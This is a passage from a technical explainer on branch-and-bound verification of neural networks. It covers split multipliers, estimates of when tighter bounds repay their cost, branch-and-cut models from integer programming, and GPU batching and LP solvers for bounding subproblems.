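Only the second step is new. Wang and colleagues note that it requires a small change to an existing CROWN program, and that for fixed multipliers the pass has the same asymptotic complexity as before. But a multiplier changes the coefficients of all earlier layers. This may reverse the sign of a coefficient, which determines whether an earlier unstable ReLU gets the cap or the lower line.

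When the pass reaches the input, the result is a linear function of x with coefficients a + Pβ and constant q·β + c. Here a and c are what plain propagation would give with the same lines, and P and q hold the contributions of the multipliers. For a box of radius ε around x₀, the bound is

g(α, β) = (a + Pβ)·x₀ − ε‖a + Pβ‖₁ + q·β + c.

The verifier uses projected gradient ascent to maximise g over all slopes between 0 and 1 and all non-negative multipliers. After each gradient step, it moves any slope outside its range to the nearer end and resets any negative multiplier to 0. As when it optimises only the slopes, it can stop after any step and still have a valid bound.

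Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient ascent, with step sizes of 0.1 for the slopes and 0.05 for the multipliers, both shrinking by 2% per step. In the example leaf, the gradient with respect to β is constant until β reaches 1, so Adam moves β by the full step size each time. After 18 steps, β would be about 0.76 and the bound about 0.01. This bound is well below the true minimum, but it is positive, so the verifier can discard the leaf.

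### When the bound equals the LP's

Wang and colleagues prove that the maximum of g equals the value of the triangle LP with all the split constraints included, provided that both methods use the same fixed intermediate bounds and that the slopes and multipliers are optimal. The proof extends the link between slopes and LP duality to the splits. The multipliers are the dual variables of the split constraints, and the optimum of a feasible LP equals the optimum of its dual. Without multipliers, even optimal slopes match only an LP that lacks the split constraints. For the active child at the start of this section, the bound is −1.75 without multipliers and −0.75 with them.

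In practice neither condition need hold, so the bound can end below the LP's value or above it, just as with slopes alone.

In a fully split leaf, no relaxation remains, so there are no slopes to choose and the intermediate bounds don't affect the result. The bound is a concave function of the multipliers alone, and its maximum is the exact minimum of f in the leaf. This makes the search complete without an LP solver. Steps of a preset size could keep jumping over the maximum, so to guarantee reaching it, Wang and colleagues suggest a line search, which chooses the length of each step by trying several. They add that most real runs finish or time out before this matters, with some unstable ReLUs still unsplit.

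With a single constraint, gradient steps are unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues use this in complete clipping, the more expensive of their two ways to tighten bounds inside a subproblem. They take a linear bound a·x + c on one neuron and one linear constraint g·x + h ≤ 0, and maximise

min over x in the box of (a + βg)·x + c + βh

over β ≥ 0. As a function of β this is concave and made of straight pieces, so unless the constraint excludes the whole box, the maximum lies at β = 0 or at a point where one of the coefficients a + βg vanishes. In the example leaf, the coefficient 1 − β vanishes at β = 1, which is the best multiplier. By the researchers' own measurement, their GPU version of this calculation is about 880 times faster than Gurobi at comparable accuracy.

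### How multipliers expose empty subproblems

Multipliers also deal with splits that contradict each other. Take two ReLUs with inputs x and x − 0.5, and suppose the verifier fixes the first as inactive and the second as active. The subproblem then requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. Giving both splits the same multiplier β adds

βx − β(x − 0.5) = 0.5β

to the expression. The x terms cancel, so the bound rises without limit as β grows, whatever f is. This is an instance of a general fact about linear programs: if no point satisfies the constraints, and the dual has any feasible point at all, the dual's value is unbounded.

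The verifier needs no separate test for this. It discards the subproblem once the bound is positive, just as it would discard one that contains inputs and satisfies the property. If it has to confirm that the subproblem is empty, it can check whether the lower bound exceeds a known upper bound on the minimum, which is impossible for a subproblem that contains any input. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes bound propagation in modern verifiers as an analysis of whether each subproblem is feasible.

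A short run of gradient steps can miss an empty subproblem, because the multipliers may not grow enough to make the bound positive. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that it never leads to a false proof. The subproblem stays on the list, and the verifier wastes time splitting it.

### How much the multipliers contribute

Wang and colleagues measured the effect in 2021 on an Nvidia RTX 3090. They used three CIFAR-10 networks, Base (3,172 ReLUs), Wide (6,244) and Deep (3,756), with 100 properties per network and a limit of one hour per property. They switched slope optimisation and multiplier optimisation on and off separately. The table covers the runs that did not optimise the intermediate bounds jointly with the final bound. It gives the average number of subproblems, with the share of properties that timed out in brackets.

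| Optimised | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes only | 233,234 (6%) | 113,017 (4%) | 260 (0%) |
| Multipliers only | 163,037 (4%) | 86,571 (2%) | 135 (0%) |
| Both | 133,346 (3%) | 73,713 (2%) | 100 (0%) |

Adding multipliers to optimised slopes cut the number of subproblems by 43% on Base, 35% on Wide and 61% on Deep. Multipliers alone did better than slopes alone on all three networks.

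With joint optimisation, adding multipliers reduced the average number of subproblems on Deep from 66 to 41, left it almost unchanged on Wide, and raised it on Base from 160,059 to 208,018. Yet fewer properties timed out on both Base and Wide. This mismatch probably arises because the averages include runs that hit the one-hour limit. On Base, the 3% of properties that timed out would account for 108 of the 118 seconds in the average running time. For those runs, the count is the number of subproblems the verifier got through in an hour, not the number a proof needs. Deep gives the cleanest comparison because nothing timed out, and there the multipliers reduced the count both with and without joint optimisation. Without joint optimisation, they saved little time on Deep (5.2 seconds against 5.8), probably because the GPU could bound up to 1,024 subproblems at once and the trees were already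 smaller than that.

A second experiment measured how much the verifier could prove in three minutes. Wang and colleagues ran their program with and without multipliers on 200 images for each of seven networks, one trained on handwritten digits and six on CIFAR-10. The version without multipliers stood in for Xu and colleagues' method and, according to the paper, performed better than the original. On the digit network, the multipliers raised the share of images proved from 66% to 70.5%. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the gain ranged from zero (46% with or without multipliers) to 8.5 percentage points (from 33% to 41.5%). These gains are due to the multipliers alone only if both versions chose their splits by the same rule.

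## When a tighter bound repays its cost

A tighter bound saves time only if it shrinks the search tree by more than it slows down each subproblem, but the verifier has to choose a bounding method before the size of the tree is known. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma et al.), which covers relaxations tighter than the triangle relaxation, gives a simple way to estimate that size in advance.

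### Estimating the size of a subtree

Let l be the cheap method's lower bound on a subproblem that it cannot prove, so l is negative. Suppose that every split raises the bound by the same amount i in both children. After d splits the bound is l + di, which reaches 0 when

d = −l/i.

If no branch ends earlier, the subtree below this subproblem is a complete binary tree of depth d. It has one node at the top, two at the next level and 2^d at the bottom, so the total is

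N = 2^(−l/i + 1) − 1.

Now suppose that a tighter method gives a bound that is higher by Δ on every subproblem, while each split still gains i. The depth falls to −(l + Δ)/i, and the tree becomes smaller by a factor of about 2^(Δ/i). If the tight method takes c times as long per subproblem, it saves time when

c < 2^(Δ/i).

The table gives three cases, all with l = −2 and Δ = 0.4. The last column is the cost ratio at which the two methods take equally long.

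| Gain per split (i) | Subproblems, cheap bound | Subproblems, tight bound | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,097,151 | 131,071 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 2,047 | 511 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 63 | 31 | 2 |

The exponent Δ/i is the number of levels of splitting that the extra tightness replaces. To break even, a method that takes twice as long per subproblem has to replace one level, and one that takes ten times as long has to replace 3.3. In the earlier results, complete clipping replaced 3.6 levels on lsnc, where it needed 3.4 to break even, but only 0.1 on nn4sys, where it needed 1.4.

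### Where extra tightness is worth most

Tightening the bound by 0.4 justifies sixteen times as much computation when each split gains 0.1, but only twice as much when each split gains 0.4. Tight bounds are therefore most valuable on problems where each split gains little. A better rule for choosing splits makes tight bounds less valuable because it raises the gain per split.

In the three-ReLU network from the previous sections, i depends heavily on which ReLU the verifier splits. The triangle LP gives a bound of −0.75 at the root. Suppose the verifier keeps the root's intermediate bounds and solves an LP for each subproblem. If it splits the third ReLU first, the bound doesn't improve in either child, and the proof takes two more levels and 15 subproblems in all. If it splits the first ReLU and then the second, the first split raises the bound to −0.25 in both children and the second proves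 all four grandchildren, for a total of 7 subproblems. The estimate is also 7 for this order, because i = 0.5 gives a depth of 1.5, which rounds up to 2, and a complete tree of depth 2 has 7 nodes. If the verifier split the third ReLU first and estimated i from that split alone, it would get 0 and predict an infinite tree.

The starting bound l has little effect on the break-even point, because it almost cancels out of the ratio. With i = 0.2 and Δ = 0.4, a tighter bound that takes four times as long to compute is worth using whether the looser bound is −2 or −20, though it saves far more time at −20.

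This changes when the faster bound is nearly tight enough. If l = −0.1 and i = 0.2, one split finishes the proof, for a total of three subproblems. A tighter method can at best prove the original subproblem without splitting, so it is never worth more than three times the compute per subproblem. Applied literally, the formula gives the tight method's tree a negative size when Δ = 0.4, so a program has to count every tree as at least one subproblem.

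The inequality also gives a stopping rule for a dual solver. Going from t steps to t + 1 multiplies the time per bound by (t + 1)/t, so the extra step reduces total time if it raises the bound by more than i·log₂((t + 1)/t). With i = 0.2, the 11th step must add about 0.028 and the 101st only about 0.003. The required improvement falls roughly as 1/t, and the solver should stop once its actual improvements are smaller than that. In De Palma and colleagues' experiments, running their dual solver for 600 iterations instead of 100 reduced the average time on two of three networks, while 1,650 iterations took longer than 600 on all three.

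### Unequal children

Real search trees are rarely complete. In the toy network of the first section, the verifier could immediately discard one child of each split, so the tree was a chain of five subproblems. Suppose the same happens with l = −2, and the surviving child's bound rises by 0.2 at each split. The trees are as deep as before, but the loose method needs 21 subproblems rather than 2,047, and the tight method needs 17 rather than 511. The tight method now saves compute only if it uses less than 1.24 times as much per subproblem as the loose one.

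Unequal gains can also have the opposite effect. Han and Kazachkov (2026), in *The Strength of Root Cuts in an Extended Abstract Branch-and-Cut Model*, use a growth rate from earlier work on integer programming that covers this case. If one child gains a and the other gains b, the tree's size grows roughly as e^(μZ), where Z is the distance to zero and μ is the positive solution of

e^(−μa) + e^(−μb) = 1.

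Extra tightness of Δ then shrinks a large tree by a factor of about e^(μΔ), which equals the earlier 2^(Δ/i) when the two children's gains, a and b, both equal i. With gains of 0.1 and 0.3, which still average 0.2, the cheap method needs 5,489 subproblems and the tight one 1,189. The tight method therefore breaks even at 4.6 times the computation per subproblem, up from 4. With gains of 0.05 and 0.35, the break-even ratio rises to about 6.2. It rises because branches where splits gain little come to make up most of the tree, an effect that the average gain over both children doesn't capture.

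### Gains that change along a branch

The gain per split may also grow or shrink as the search goes deeper, which can greatly change how much a tighter bound reduces the size of the tree. Suppose a branch's lower bound starts at −2 and must reach 0. The first five splits gain 0.3 each, and the next five gain 0.1 each. The faster, looser method needs ten levels, as it would with a constant gain of 0.2. A method that is tighter by 0.4 needs six, so its tree has 127 subproblems, about one-sixteenth as many. If the small gains come first, the tighter method needs nine levels and has 1,023 subproblems, about half as many as the looser one.

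The average gain, the starting bound and Δ are the same in both cases, yet the break-even cost ratio is 16 in one and 2 in the other. Extra tightness removes levels from the bottom of the tree, so the ratio depends on the gain from the last splits before the proof. De Palma and colleagues estimate i with a moving average that gives more weight to recent splits. This helps, but the verifier still has to extrapolate to splits it hasn't made yet.

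Even without such trends, errors in i matter because i appears in an exponent. If the true gain is 0.2, the verifier should accept a cost ratio of up to 4. An estimate of 0.15 raises that limit to 6.3, and an estimate of 0.25 lowers it to 3. An error in l changes the size of both estimated trees by about the same factor, so it has little effect on the decision.

### When the tight method changes the gain per split

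De Palma and colleagues measure Δ once, at the root, and use the same gain per split, i, for both methods. Neither the constant Δ nor the shared i can hold all the way down the tree. Once a branch has no unstable ReLUs left, the triangle LP and any tighter relaxation are both exact, so Δ is 0. Along such a branch, the tighter method starts with a higher bound and ends with the same one, so its splits must gain less on average than the triangle LP's.

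Smaller gains per split can cancel the benefit of a tighter bound completely. With l = −2 and Δ = 0.4, suppose each split gains 0.2 under the cheap method but only 0.16 under the tight one. The cheap method has to close a gap of 2 and the tight method a gap of 1.6, so both need ten levels of splits. Both trees have 2,047 subproblems, and any extra computation spent on the tighter bound is wasted. The estimate is safer when the verifier discards most subproblems long before it runs out of unstable ReLUs.

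A tight method can also raise the gain. Write i′ for its gain per split. Its tree has depth −(l + Δ)/i′, and the break-even condition becomes

c < 2^(−l/i + (l + Δ)/i′).

With i = 0.2, i′ = 0.25 and the other values as before, the tight tree has about 168 subproblems, so the tight method can take up to 12 times as long per subproblem, rather than 4 times, and still break even. This break-even ratio now depends on the starting bound l. It rises to 48 if l is −4 instead of −2, because the tight method improves the bound by more at every additional level.

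Split multipliers change i but not Δ. The root has no splits for them to act on, so Δ is 0, and an estimate based only on the root bound would show no benefit. Yet they cut the number of subproblems by up to 61% in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In the formula, raising the gain from 0.2 to 0.25 with Δ = 0 reduces the number of subproblems from 2,047 to 511, the same saving as a root improvement of 0.4.

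Tightening a relaxation can even enlarge the tree. Han and Kazachkov cite a proof by Shah, Dey and Molinaro that adding a single constraint can make branch and bound exponentially worse in integer programming. De Palma and colleagues' estimate excludes this, since a positive Δ with a fixed i can only shorten branches. If a verifier's rule for choosing splits depends on the relaxation, a tighter relaxation may lead to different splits, which may gain less.

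The cost ratio c is uncertain too. De Palma and colleagues call their value a rough estimate, and on a GPU it varies with the number of subproblems in a batch. The inequality also assumes that the verifier uses one method throughout the subtree, which is wasteful. In the case with 511 subproblems, 255 are inner nodes that the tight method fails to prove anyway. If the verifier could use the looser bound on those and the tight bound only on the 256 leaves, the tight bound would be worth using for values of c up to 7 rather than 4. But it is hard to know in advance which subproblems will be leaves.

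Given these approximations, the formula is more useful for separating clear cases than for deciding close ones. A method that takes twice as much computation and replaces five levels of splitting will probably be worthwhile even if the estimate of i is poor, but one that takes four times as much and appears to replace two and a half levels might not be.

### Cuts and branches in integer programming

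Solvers for integer programs face a similar choice between branching and adding cutting planes. A cutting plane, or cut, is a linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation without removing any true solution. *An Abstract Model for Branch and Cut* (Kazachkov, Le Bodic and Sankaranarayanan, 2021) studies a model where both operations close the same gap. Each branch raises the bound by i in both children and adds two nodes. Each round of cuts raises the bound by a smaller amount g but adds only one node, since it doesn't divide the problem.

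To close a gap of Z with k rounds of cuts at the root, the solver needs

k + 2^(d + 1) − 1 nodes, where d is (Z − kg)/i rounded up, or 0 if that is negative.

With Z = 6, i = 3 and g = 1, branching alone and cutting alone each take 7 nodes, while three rounds of cuts followed by one branch take 6.

Because the number of levels is rounded up, the tree shrinks in jumps as the bound tightens, which De Palma and colleagues' smooth formula does not capture. Suppose Z is 8 and the other values are unchanged. Branching alone takes 15 nodes. One round of cuts raises the total to 16, because the remaining gap of 7 still needs three levels of branching. A second round reduces the gap to 6, which needs only two levels, and the total falls to 9. A solver that tested cuts one round at a time would reject the first and never find this saving. A verifier can make the same mistake when it tests tighter bounds.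 In a tree with equal gains, an improvement smaller than i may save nothing or may remove half the subproblems, depending on how close the last level was to a proof. When gains vary between branches, these jumps partly average out.

If every round of cuts is equally strong, cuts eventually beat branching by a wide margin. Removing a level of branching takes about i/g rounds of cuts, no matter how many nodes the level has. Kazachkov and colleagues show that the smallest tree then has at most log₂(i/g) levels of branching, up to rounding, however large the gap is. Their example, taken from earlier work, is choosing as many vertices as possible from m separate triangles without choosing two that share an edge. The true answer is m, but the LP relaxation gives 3m/2 by choosing half of each vertex. A branch or a cut can fix one triangle, which reduces the gap by 1/2. Cuts alone need m rounds,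 whereas branching alone produces 2^(m + 1) − 1 nodes.

Cuts usually weaken from round to round, however. Kazachkov and colleagues applied up to 100 rounds of a standard kind of cut to 12 problems from a public library, which they don't claim are representative. The improvement per round tended to shrink, and the time to solve the LP grew roughly linearly with the number of cuts. They therefore also analyse a model where round k gains g/k. As the gap grows, their near-optimal strategy closes a fixed share of it with cuts,

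g ln 2 / (i + g ln 2),

and the rest by branching. If the first round of cuts gains as much as a branch, this share is 41%.

So far these results count nodes, but cuts also slow down every later LP. Han and Kazachkov give the running time of a tree with k rounds of cuts at the root as

T(k) + w(k) · p(Z − G).

Here T(k) is the time spent on the k cut nodes, including generating the cuts, and G is the total gain from the rounds. Each later node takes w(k) times as long as a node without cuts, and p(z) is the number of nodes that branching alone needs to close a gap of z. Cuts save time if this total is below p(Z). When the tree is large and symmetric, T(k) is negligible and the condition reduces to w(k) < 2^(G/i). This is De Palma and colleagues' inequality, with G in place of Δ and w(k) in place of c.

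The two settings differ as problems get harder. Kazachkov and colleagues prove that if the time per node grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of cuts, and the cuts keep their strength, then cuts are always worth adding once the gap is large enough. The solver can keep adding cuts, so G can grow with Z. A verifier that uses a single relaxation can't increase Δ beyond what that relaxation allows. So if i stays the same, a worse starting bound doesn't justify slowing each node by a factor of more than 2^(Δ/i).

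Han and Kazachkov also consider a solver that can add only one round of cuts on each branch, where that round improves the bound by no more than a split does. Cuts then never reduce the total time if they more than double the time per node, which matches the break-even ratio of 2 for Δ = i. Even a faster round may not help. If it improves the bound by 1 while the gap and the improvements from branching are all even, it can't remove a level anywhere in the tree.

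In these models, if both children always gain the same amount, at least one fastest tree has all its cuts at the root. This can fail when the gains are unequal. Kazachkov and colleagues give an example with a gap of 7, where a branch gains 3 in one child and 7 in the other. Each round of cuts gains 2 and adds half the original time to each later node. Branching alone takes 7 units of time, and two rounds of cuts followed by a branch take 8.5. The fastest tree takes 6.5 units. It branches first, which proves one child immediately, and then adds two rounds of cuts to the other child only.

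## Bounding many subproblems at once on a GPU

The break-even calculations so far used a fixed time per subproblem for each bounding method. On a GPU, that time also depends on how many subproblems the GPU bounds at once. The time per subproblem can be hundreds of times longer when the GPU bounds one alone than when it bounds a full batch.

### Where the parallel work comes from

A GPU has thousands of small arithmetic units, and it is fast only when most of them have something to do. De Palma and colleagues keep them busy in three ways:

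- Inside each operation. Passing numbers through a layer is a matrix product or a convolution, made of many multiplications that don't depend on each other. The software libraries for training neural networks already run these in parallel.
- Over the neurons of a layer. The intermediate bounds for one layer can form a single batch, as noted earlier.
- Over subproblems. All the nodes of a search tree share the network's weights, so one operation can serve many nodes.

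Some of the work must be done in sequence, which sets a minimum running time however much hardware is available. A backward pass goes through the layers one after another, each step of gradient ascent starts from the result of the last, and the verifier cannot split a subproblem until it has tried to bound it.

Batching over subproblems matters most for the final bound. For a single subproblem, the backward pass multiplies one row of coefficients by each weight matrix W, so the GPU fetches every weight from memory and uses it once. If the verifier stacks 1,000 subproblems as rows, the GPU can fetch each weight once and use it 1,000 times. Stacking works because every row uses the same W, even though the slopes and split multipliers differ.

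### One batch from start to finish

De Palma and colleagues' verifier repeats the following round:

1. It takes the B subproblems with the lowest bounds off the list.
2. It chooses a ReLU to split in each one, which gives 2B children.
3. If it is set to update intermediate bounds after a split, it does so for all the children together, one layer at a time.
4. It computes the 2B final bounds and checks the inputs they yield for counterexamples.
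5. It discards the children with positive bounds and returns the rest to the list.

In their 2021 experiments, B ranged from 100 to 1,600, and step 3 ran up to 45,000 bound computations at once. Some layers need more computations than that. The second layer of Base, their smallest network, has 1,024 ReLUs, so computing both bounds on each ReLU for 200 children would take 409,600 computations, which the program would have to split into batches.

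Bounding B subproblems at a time changes the search order, since a verifier that took one at a time might reach some of them much later. This adds no work if the property is true, but if it is false, the verifier may bound some of the batch unnecessarily.

The loop has hardly changed since. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) still picks a batch, splits it and bounds the children. Zhou and colleagues do the same when they split the input region, except that each subproblem also carries linear constraints saved from the previous round.

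### Time per batch and time per subproblem

A small batch leaves most of the GPU idle, so adding subproblems to it barely changes the running time. Once the GPU is full, extra subproblems must wait for earlier work to finish, and the running time grows in proportion to the number added.

Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026), in *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, measured this curve for the matrix products in their LP solver, where each column of one matrix belongs to a different LP. On an Nvidia RTX 4500 Ada, the products took about 0.03 milliseconds for any batch from 32 to 512 columns, so the time per column fell by a factor of 16 over that range. Larger batches took longer. The matrix came from a scheduling problem rather than a neural network, and the batch size at which the time starts to rise depends on the matrix, the GPU and the software. Blin and colleagues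 say that the best batch size can't be predicted, so their program times a few products before it starts the search.

A simple model of the curve is

time for a batch of n subproblems = t₀ · max(1, n/n₀),

where n₀ is the number that fills the device. As an illustration, take t₀ = 20 milliseconds and n₀ = 512.

| Subproblems in the batch | Time per batch | Time per subproblem | Subproblems per second |
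|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 ms | 10 ms | 100 |
| 64 | 20 ms | 0.31 ms | 3,200 |
| 512 | 20 ms | 0.039 ms | 25,600 |
| 2,048 | 80 ms | 0.039 ms | 25,600 |

The nearly empty batch takes 256 times as long per subproblem as the full one. Increasing the batch size beyond 512 uses more memory without reducing the time per subproblem any further.

The effect on a whole search is smaller. In 2020, Xu and colleagues ran two versions of their verifier on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti. One split one subproblem at a time, and the other split them in batches of 400 for the Base network and 200 for the larger Wide and Deep networks. Both versions optimised the slopes. The table gives average times in seconds.

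| Properties | One at a time | Batches | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 94.1 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| Base, medium | 361.5 | 42.0 | 8.6 |
| Base, hard | 1,384.2 | 633.9 | 2.2 |
| Wide | 736.6 | 375.2 | 2.0 |
| Deep | 287.3 | 81.6 | 3.5 |

The one-hour time limit partly explains the low ratios for the hard properties and for Wide. With batches, 13% of the hard properties and 8.5% of those for Wide still timed out, and these would account for most of the average time. None of the easy properties timed out, yet batches of 400 made the search only eight times faster. Their trees averaged about 2,600 subproblems, so a search consisted of a few batches, the first of which were nearly empty. A single subproblem also uses more than 1/400 of the GPU, because the work inside each operation is already parallel.

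Batching did not make up for loose bounds in Xu and colleagues' verifier. With fixed slopes, the verifier was slightly slower on all five sets than a baseline that solved LPs on a CPU, even though it used the same batch sizes.

### What a narrow tree does to the break-even point

Every search starts with one subproblem, the root. In the illustration, the first ten levels of a complete tree hold 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 subproblems, and each level takes one 20-millisecond batch. Bounding these 1,023 subproblems therefore takes 200 milliseconds, while bounding the 1,024 in the next level takes only 40.

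A tree that stays narrow never fills the GPU. Suppose the verifier can discard one child after every split, so each batch holds two children. A hundred splits then bound 200 subproblems in 2 seconds, ten times as long as the complete tree of 1,023 subproblems takes. While the tree is narrow, the running time depends on the number of levels and hardly at all on the number of subproblems.

This makes extra tightness less valuable than the formula in the previous section suggests. In one case there, the fast bound led to 2,047 subproblems and the tight one to 511, so the tight method could take up to 4 times as long per subproblem before it became slower overall. On the illustrative GPU, the fast method takes 240 milliseconds for its eleven levels. The tight method needs nine levels, each of which fits in one batch, so it takes 180c milliseconds if each of its batches takes c times as long.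 The two methods take equal time at c = 1.33. If the starting bound is −4 instead of −2, the fast method takes 82.1 seconds and the tight one 20.6c seconds, so the value of c at which they are equal returns almost to 4, because nearly all the subproblems in a large tree are in full batches.

This assumes that the tight method is slower by the same factor in small and large batches, which is reasonable if it simply takes more steps of gradient ascent. A method that instead does more work in parallel at each step can give tighter bounds in little more time than the faster method, as long as most of the GPU is idle.

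The verifier can also use idle GPU capacity to choose better splits. De Palma and colleagues choose at most two candidate ReLUs per layer, compute quick bounds on the children each would produce, and split on the most promising one. They found that this took negligible time compared with computing the final bounds. Blin and colleagues argue that integer-programming solvers should use GPUs to run in full the tests they now approximate on CPUs to save time. One of their examples is strong branching, which solves an LP for both children of every candidate split.

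### Splitting several ReLUs to fill a batch

The verifier can widen a narrow tree by splitting several ReLUs in one round. Xu and colleagues note that a batch of n can either hold the children of n/2 subproblems or extend the tree below one subproblem by log₂ n levels. Splitting nine ReLUs at the root produces 512 subproblems, one for each combination of splits. In the illustration, the verifier bounds them all in 20 milliseconds, compared with 180 if it splits one level at a time. The algorithm published by Xu and colleagues instead uses a smaller batch when the list holds fewer than n subproblems.

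The verifier wastes some work by skipping the levels in between, where it might have discarded a subproblem early. If one split would have proved a child, the verifier bounds 256 of that child's descendants instead. This takes no extra time on an otherwise idle GPU if the descendants' bounds are also positive. Plain propagation doesn't guarantee that they are, since a split can lower the bound it computes.

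The choice of ReLUs matters more. A verifier that splits one ReLU at a time can choose a different one in each branch, taking the earlier splits into account. If it picks nine at the root, every branch splits the same nine. Suppose these raise the bound only as much as six well-chosen splits would have. The verifier then has 512 subproblems instead of 64 for the same bound, and the rest of the search is eight times as large. In a search that runs for minutes, this outweighs the 160 milliseconds saved at the start.

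In the three-ReLU network from the earlier sections, splitting the first and second ReLUs together gives four subproblems, and the LP proves all of them. Counting the root, this takes two batches and five subproblems, while splitting one ReLU at a time takes three batches and seven subproblems. If the verifier splits the first and third ReLUs together instead, the LP proves none of the four subproblems, and the verifier needs another batch of eight.

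### Memory

The batch also has to fit in the GPU's memory. For each subproblem, the verifier stores a lower bound, an upper bound and a slope for every ReLU, plus one multiplier per split. Base has 3,172 ReLUs, so the bounds and slopes take about 38 kilobytes at 4 bytes per number, and the multipliers add little. Even 12,000 subproblems, the point at which Xu and colleagues' verifier turned to its LP solver, need less than half a gigabyte for these values.

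The calculation itself takes far more memory. To bound the 1,024 neurons of the second layer by a backward pass, the verifier keeps one row of coefficients per neuron, with an entry for each of the first layer's 2,048 outputs. The lower bounds alone take 8.4 megabytes per subproblem, or 3.4 gigabytes for 400 children. The upper bounds take the same amount again, on a GPU with 11 gigabytes. Gradient ascent needs even more memory because it keeps intermediate results for computing the gradient, and cutting planes need room for their own multipliers. A final bound has only one row, so its coefficients take about a thousandth as much memory, and a verifier that computes only this bound for each subproblem can use much larger batches.

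Most of those stored coefficients are zeros. A neuron in Base's second layer is connected to only 128 of the 2,048 outputs, because a convolution covers a small patch of the image. According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), standard deep-learning libraries could not exploit such patterns, so they were too slow and used too much memory for large networks. The paper's tool, GPUPoly, uses custom GPU code and handled networks of up to about a million neurons. Xu and colleagues object that it is hard to get gradients from such code, and without gradients a verifier can't easily optimise the slopes.

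Batch sizes therefore still vary widely with the network. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies networks against changes to a limited number of inputs, bounds individual nodes in batches of 4,000 for fully connected networks and 200 for convolutional ones, but only 5 on one benchmark.

### Uneven batches and data transfers

A batch normally runs the same number of steps for all its members, although some need fewer than others. De Palma and colleagues note that it isn't clear in advance how tight the bounds for a mixed batch need to be. Suppose 500 of 512 subproblems have positive bounds after 10 steps, and the other 12 need 100. If the whole batch runs for 100 steps, it performs 51,200 steps in total, of which only 6,200 are necessary.

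The verifier can drop finished members, as Blin and colleagues do by moving finished LPs to the end of the batch and no longer updating them. The matrix products then shrink as the run goes on. On the flat part of the curve, however, a batch of 12 takes as long as one of 512, so dropping 500 members in this example saves no time. It saves time if the original batch was larger than the device could hold. With ten times as many subproblems in the same proportions, the running time falls from 1,000 units to 190, where a unit is the time a full device takes for one step. If the original batch fit on the device, the verifier has to fill the empty places with new subproblems, which complicates the program because the members are then at different steps.

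Moving data between the GPU and the computer's main memory also takes time, and Blin and colleagues warn that this could make a naive batched solver very inefficient. At an assumed 10 gigabytes per second, copying the stored data for 512 subproblems of Base takes about 2 milliseconds in each direction, or 4 in total. That is tolerable if bounding the batch takes 20 milliseconds, but if bounding takes only 2, the transfers take twice as long as the bounding. Sending only what changed can reduce the transfers. In Blin and colleagues' strong branching, each LP differs from the others in a single variable's range, so the program looks up that one number instead of building a full copy of the ranges for every LP.

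### Linear programs on CPUs and GPUs

The simplex method, which most LP solvers use inside branch and bound, is hard to run on many subproblems at once. It moves from corner to corner of the feasible region, and each move, called a pivot, depends on the last. *B³-PWL* (Guan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies these sequential pivots and the matrix factorisations behind them as the obstacles on a GPU. Two subproblems soon reach different corners and need different factorisations, so they no longer share one large operation as two backward passes do.

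A CPU with several cores can solve one LP on each. De Palma and colleagues ran Gurobi on six cores of an Intel i7-6850K and their proximal solver on an Nvidia Titan Xp, where it bounded 300 subproblems of Base at once. Dividing the average number of subproblems by the average time gives about 5 per second for Gurobi and 206 for the proximal solver. Gurobi would need about 240 cores to match that rate, even if its speed grew in proportion to the number of cores, though each LP gives a tighter bound.

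Propagation also runs faster with more CPU cores. Xu and colleagues ran their verifier without a GPU on one, two, four and eight cores. Each doubling made it faster, but by less than twofold, and eight cores were still far slower than one core with a GPU. Even on one core without a GPU, the verifier was much faster than the LP-based baseline, so the GPU explains only part of propagation's advantage.

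A newer group of LP solvers avoids pivots altogether. For an LP that minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with every entry of x in a known range, they look for

max over y ≥ 0 of (min over x in its ranges of c·x + y·(b − Ax)).

Each iteration takes a small step in x, then one in y, and moves any value outside its range back to the nearest endpoint. Most of the computation is one multiplication by A and one by its transpose, which suits a GPU. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes PDLP, the best-known solver of this kind, and *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a faster GPU version.

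The method is related to the dual solvers described earlier, but it is general-purpose. A verifier can likewise stop it at any step, because the verifier has a range for every variable and can compute the inner minimum exactly for whatever y the solver has reached.

Blin and colleagues extend the method to batches of LPs that share the matrix A. ReLU splits fit this form if the verifier keeps the root's intermediate bounds. Making a ReLU active turns y ≥ z into y = z and restricts z to non-negative values, while making it inactive limits y and z to at most 0. Both changes affect only the limits, so the subproblems still share A. If the verifier recomputes the intermediate bounds, the slopes of the upper constraints on y also change, and each subproblem has its own matrix. Guan and colleagues handle batches with different matrices by cutting each matrix into small tiles and skipping those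 that contain only zeros.

Two solvers from 2026 use batched LPs as the main bounding step of a search, though not for neural networks. Guan and colleagues' solver handles optimisation with piecewise-linear functions, and on 43 problems it was on average 9.25 times as fast as Nvidia's solver, cuOpt. The solver in *First-Order Primal-Dual Repairs for Scalable Branch and Bound* (2026) processes up to 512 nodes at once and corrects each approximate solution to get a valid bound before discarding a node. Empty subproblems need separate treatment because their LPs have no solution to converge to. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) presents a GPU solver that can return a proof that an LP is infeasible.

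These solvers seem unlikely to displace propagation. Guan and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN can do without them because a network's layers allow fast propagation, and because a verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so a loose bound is often enough. Their own problems require the exact minimum. The case for LPs is stronger for the few properties that every other method has failed to settle. *Fit-LRP* (2026) solves LPs on a CPU to find the best linear bounds for networks in physical control systems, and reports that it can beat GPU-based branch and bound on the hardest instances, but it still has no GPU version.

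## Linear programs, dual solvers and propagation compared in one search

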